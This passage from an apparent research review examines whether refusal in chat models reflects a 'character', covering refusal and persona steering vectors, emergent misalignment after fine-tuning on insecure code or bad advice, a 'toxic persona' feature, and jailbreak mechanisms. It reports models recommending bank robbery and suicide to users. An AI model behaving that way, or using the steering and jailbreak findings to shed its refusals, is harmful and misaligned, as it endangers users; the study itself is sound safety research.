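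It is less clear that the direction represents a character. The opposing instructions explicitly told the model to refuse, so the direction may separate instructions to answer from instructions to refuse. Safety-derived refusal directions barely control refusal on instruction, which would explain the low cosine even if the direction does not represent a character. Zhong and Li also did not remove the persona direction from an unsteered model, so they showed that adding compliance can block refusals but not that ordinary refusals depend on the persona.

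### The model's picture of the user

The user's perceived character also affects whether a model refuses. Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Who's asking?*, steered Llama 2 13B with vectors for kinds of user, such as altruistic, selfish or law-abiding, and gave it 100 harmful requests that another model had reworded to sound innocent. Without steering, it answered 39 per cent. Adding the "selfish" vector lowered this to 23 per cent, and subtracting the vector raised it to 53 per cent. Describing the user in the prompt worked less well, and most descriptions of an antisocial user made the model refuse more.

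The team reports that steering the user persona worked better than steering refusal itself, which raised the answer rate only to 42 per cent. But their refusal vector came from yes-or-no questions asking the model whether it was appropriate to respond, rather than from harmful and harmless requests, so the comparison doesn't show that user personas beat the usual refusal direction. With 100 requests, differences of a few points also mean little. Even a vector for users who prefer coffee to tea raised the rate to 45 per cent. The 30-point gap between adding and subtracting selfishness is much harder to dismiss as chance.

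To find out how the vectors worked, Ghandeharioun and colleagues copied steered activations into a prompt that asked the model to explain the motive for the request. When they subtracted the selfishness vector, the model gave innocent explanations. For example, it interpreted a request for misinformation about a current event as a plan for a fictional study that would teach readers to think critically. This suggests that the user persona affects refusal early, by changing how harmful the request seems, whereas Zhong and Li's persona direction acts after the model has detected the harm.

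The persona vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.59 with the team's refusal vector, and the "selfish" vector reached 0.88. Subtracting the "selfish" vector therefore also subtracts a good deal of refusal, which may be a simpler explanation for its effect. Some of the similarity comes from the method, because the vectors being compared all point towards the answer "yes". But a vector so close to refusal is poor evidence that the model's picture of the user is a separate influence.

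### Emergent misalignment

If training on good examples selects a good character, training on bad examples should select a bad one. Betley and colleagues found something like this by accident. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that they fine-tuned chat models on code with security holes, and the models became hostile and harmful in unrelated conversations. Secure code did not have this effect, nor did insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. This broad change after narrow training is called emergent misalignment.

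In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4o with 6,000 examples of bad advice in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. A model trained only on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. Training on correct advice in the same fields caused no misalignment.

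The team also trained a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse, and it became about as broadly misaligned as the ordinary version. Emergent misalignment therefore can't consist only of lost refusals. If an override along one refusal direction were all that separated a chat model from harmful behaviour, the training should have made a model without that override only slightly worse.

Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations to find what had changed. They ranked the features by how much more active they became after the bad training, steered the model with the top 1,000, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment best. The most effective one responds to quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text, and to jailbreaks that ask the model to adopt a persona. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made the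 original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. Its activity also separated every misaligned model from every aligned one. When 5 per cent of the training examples were bad, the feature was already more active, although the model scored zero for misalignment.

Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm, and their effects differ. The toxic persona feature makes the model recommend crimes but doesn't make it less accurate, while a feature for satire does cause factual errors. Each bad dataset produced a different mixture of misbehaviour, which no single feature reproduced. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in four open models. Training on bad data strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm and deception, and weakened features for the assistant's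 identity. Steering single features in aligned models produced misalignment rates of up to 62 per cent.

### Is there one misalignment direction?

Soligo and colleagues (2025) made the stronger claim that different kinds of bad training converge on one direction. According to Wang and colleagues, Soligo's team computed a direction by subtracting a misaligned model's average activation on well-behaved replies from its average activation on misaligned ones. Adding this direction to an aligned model made it misaligned, and erasing it from models trained on other bad datasets made them better behaved. Directions from different datasets mostly had cosines above 0.8 with each other. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behaviour* reports some convergence in the weights too, with relatively high cosines between the weight changes from different harmful tasks.

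Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that the convergence depends on the format of the data. In Olmo 3.1 32B, the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice had an average cosine of 0.77, but the cosine between the medical and insecure-code directions was −0.04. In Qwen 2.5 32B, rewriting the medical advice as code was enough to lower the cosine with the original direction to 0.46. In the Olmo model trained on bad medical advice, erasing the model's own misalignment direction cut misaligned replies from 4.5 to 1.3 per cent, while erasing the insecure-code direction raised them to 15.3 per cent.

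So the direction that Soligo and colleagues found is common to datasets of people asking for advice, but perhaps not to all bad training. Li and colleagues also object to the idea that the models adopt an evil character, which they argue should be evil on all prompts. They used the model's activations before the bad training to measure how far each test prompt was from the training data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the trained models behaved worse on prompts nearer the training data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. On a broader set of prompts, the average correlation was −0.75 for four trained models and −0.08 when the team instead instructed the same models to be evil.

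The averages hide large differences between models. In Olmo, the correlation was −0.66 for the instructed model and −0.65 for the trained one, while in Gemma the instructed model's correlation was strongly positive. The team also chose the layer with the best correlation and averaged prompts in groups of up to 20, which tends to make correlations look stronger. The character account also doesn't require a complete switch. A model might give the bad character more weight in contexts that resemble the training data, which would produce the same gradient.

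The evidence from how easily the effect reverses has a different weakness. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, 35 training steps on secure code almost eliminated the misalignment, which looks like a return to a familiar character. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes a similarly quick recovery that depended largely on the length of the training replies. Once the lengths matched, models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. The paper also finds only limited evidence of stable internal signs of misalignment.

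### From narrow fine-tuning to post-training

These experiments show that a small, low-dimensional change can alter behaviour broadly. Wang and colleagues report that Turner and colleagues produced emergent misalignment with a rank-1 change to a single weight matrix. Such a change can write along only one direction, but the experimenters allowed the model no other kind. A few thousand examples that share one fault also put little pressure on the model to change in other ways. Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, taught mathematics, coding and conversation along with refusal.

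Wang and colleagues expected misaligned features to stand out under their method because the training was brief and narrow, and they suggest that studying longer training might require other tools. Emergent misalignment is therefore good evidence that models have inherited directions along which their character can move easily, but much weaker evidence that ordinary post-training consists mainly of moving the model along them.

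The work on the assistant axis comes closer to answering the question, because it concerns fully trained chat models. But Lu and colleagues measured where the assistant lies among the roles, not how much of the difference between a base model and its chat version lies along the axis. Together, the main persona directions accounted for only 19 to 34 per cent of the variation in activations during ordinary chat. Much of the rest probably concerns subject matter and syntax, so these figures don't put an upper limit on what post-training changed.

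### Where the accounts predict different things

The character account and the refusal-direction account can both be true if the refusal direction is how the assistant refuses. They differ on what else should change when refusal does. If refusing is only one expression of a character, making a model comply should also change its other behaviour, at least when this is done through training. A model whose refusal has a separate control could stop refusing and otherwise remain the same assistant.

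Ablation results fit better with the view that refusal is controlled separately from the model's character, because most models keep their general abilities when the refusal direction is removed. Of three models tested for moral judgement, only Llama 3.1 8B clearly got worse.

Training a model to comply gives a different result from erasing the refusal direction. OpenAI's version of GPT-4o that never learned to refuse was trained to answer every request, including requests for cruel insults and dangerous instructions. It then produced harmful content that nobody had asked for, and scored 7 per cent for misalignment before any training on bad advice. In about half of these cases, it recommended suicide to a user with an ordinary problem. Wang and colleagues think this behaviour spread from the training to comply. The loss of refusals alone would not explain it. The two results are compatible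 if the refusal direction lies close to the output, so that erasing it leaves the model's character unchanged, and training to comply also changes whatever produces the refusals.

Jailbreaks made of meaningless text count against this account, because a careful assistant has no obvious reason to become more obliging after reading gibberish. Marks and colleagues suggest that such strings corrupt the model's portrayal of the character, much as drink might spoil an author's writing. That is possible, but the extra assumption makes the account harder to test. The refusal-direction account covers these jailbreaks directly, since one such string lowered activity along the refusal direction in Qwen 1.8B.

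Role-play jailbreaks would be a better test than either. Researchers could measure activity along both the assistant axis and the refusal direction as the jailbreak starts to work, then separately restore each to its normal level. If restoring the assistant axis brought back refusal activity in later layers, but restoring the refusal direction did not bring back the assistant's manner, refusal would depend on character and not the reverse.

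### Character or correlated directions

All of this might be true even if the model has nothing that deserves to be called character. At least in text, people who write malicious code are also more likely to insult others and break the law. A model that has learned such patterns may represent these traits along overlapping directions, so that changing one also changes the others. Marks and colleagues themselves report that an "evil" persona direction breaks down into features for manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories.

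In *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues use this to offer a rival explanation of emergent misalignment. Suppose the feature for insecure code has the direction (1, 0) and the feature for malice has the direction (0.6, 0.8). Training that moves the activation by 1 along the first direction also moves it by 0.6 along the second. The overlap is enough to increase malice, so this explanation doesn't need a character that links insecure code to malice.

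The best reply to the view that only overlap between features matters comes from experiments that train the model on the same insecure code but change the user's prompt. When the prompt explicitly asks for insecure code, the training no longer makes the model broadly misaligned. Marks and colleagues argue that this is because writing bad code on request is no evidence of malice. If only overlap mattered, the same code should have strengthened the same neighbouring features in both cases.

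But asking for insecure code also changes how much the model has to learn. Suppose it would write the insecure line with probability 0.05 when asked for ordinary code and 0.9 when asked for insecure code. The effect of each training step is proportional to one minus that probability, which is 0.95 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. Every overlapping feature would then move about a tenth as far in the second case, and the misalignment might fade for that reason alone. Researchers could check by training the model that is asked for insecure code until its insecure-code feature has moved as far as the first model's. If it also became hostile in unrelated conversations, overlapping directions would be enough to explain emergent misalignment. If it stayed well behaved, the first model must have learned something about who would write such code, and why.
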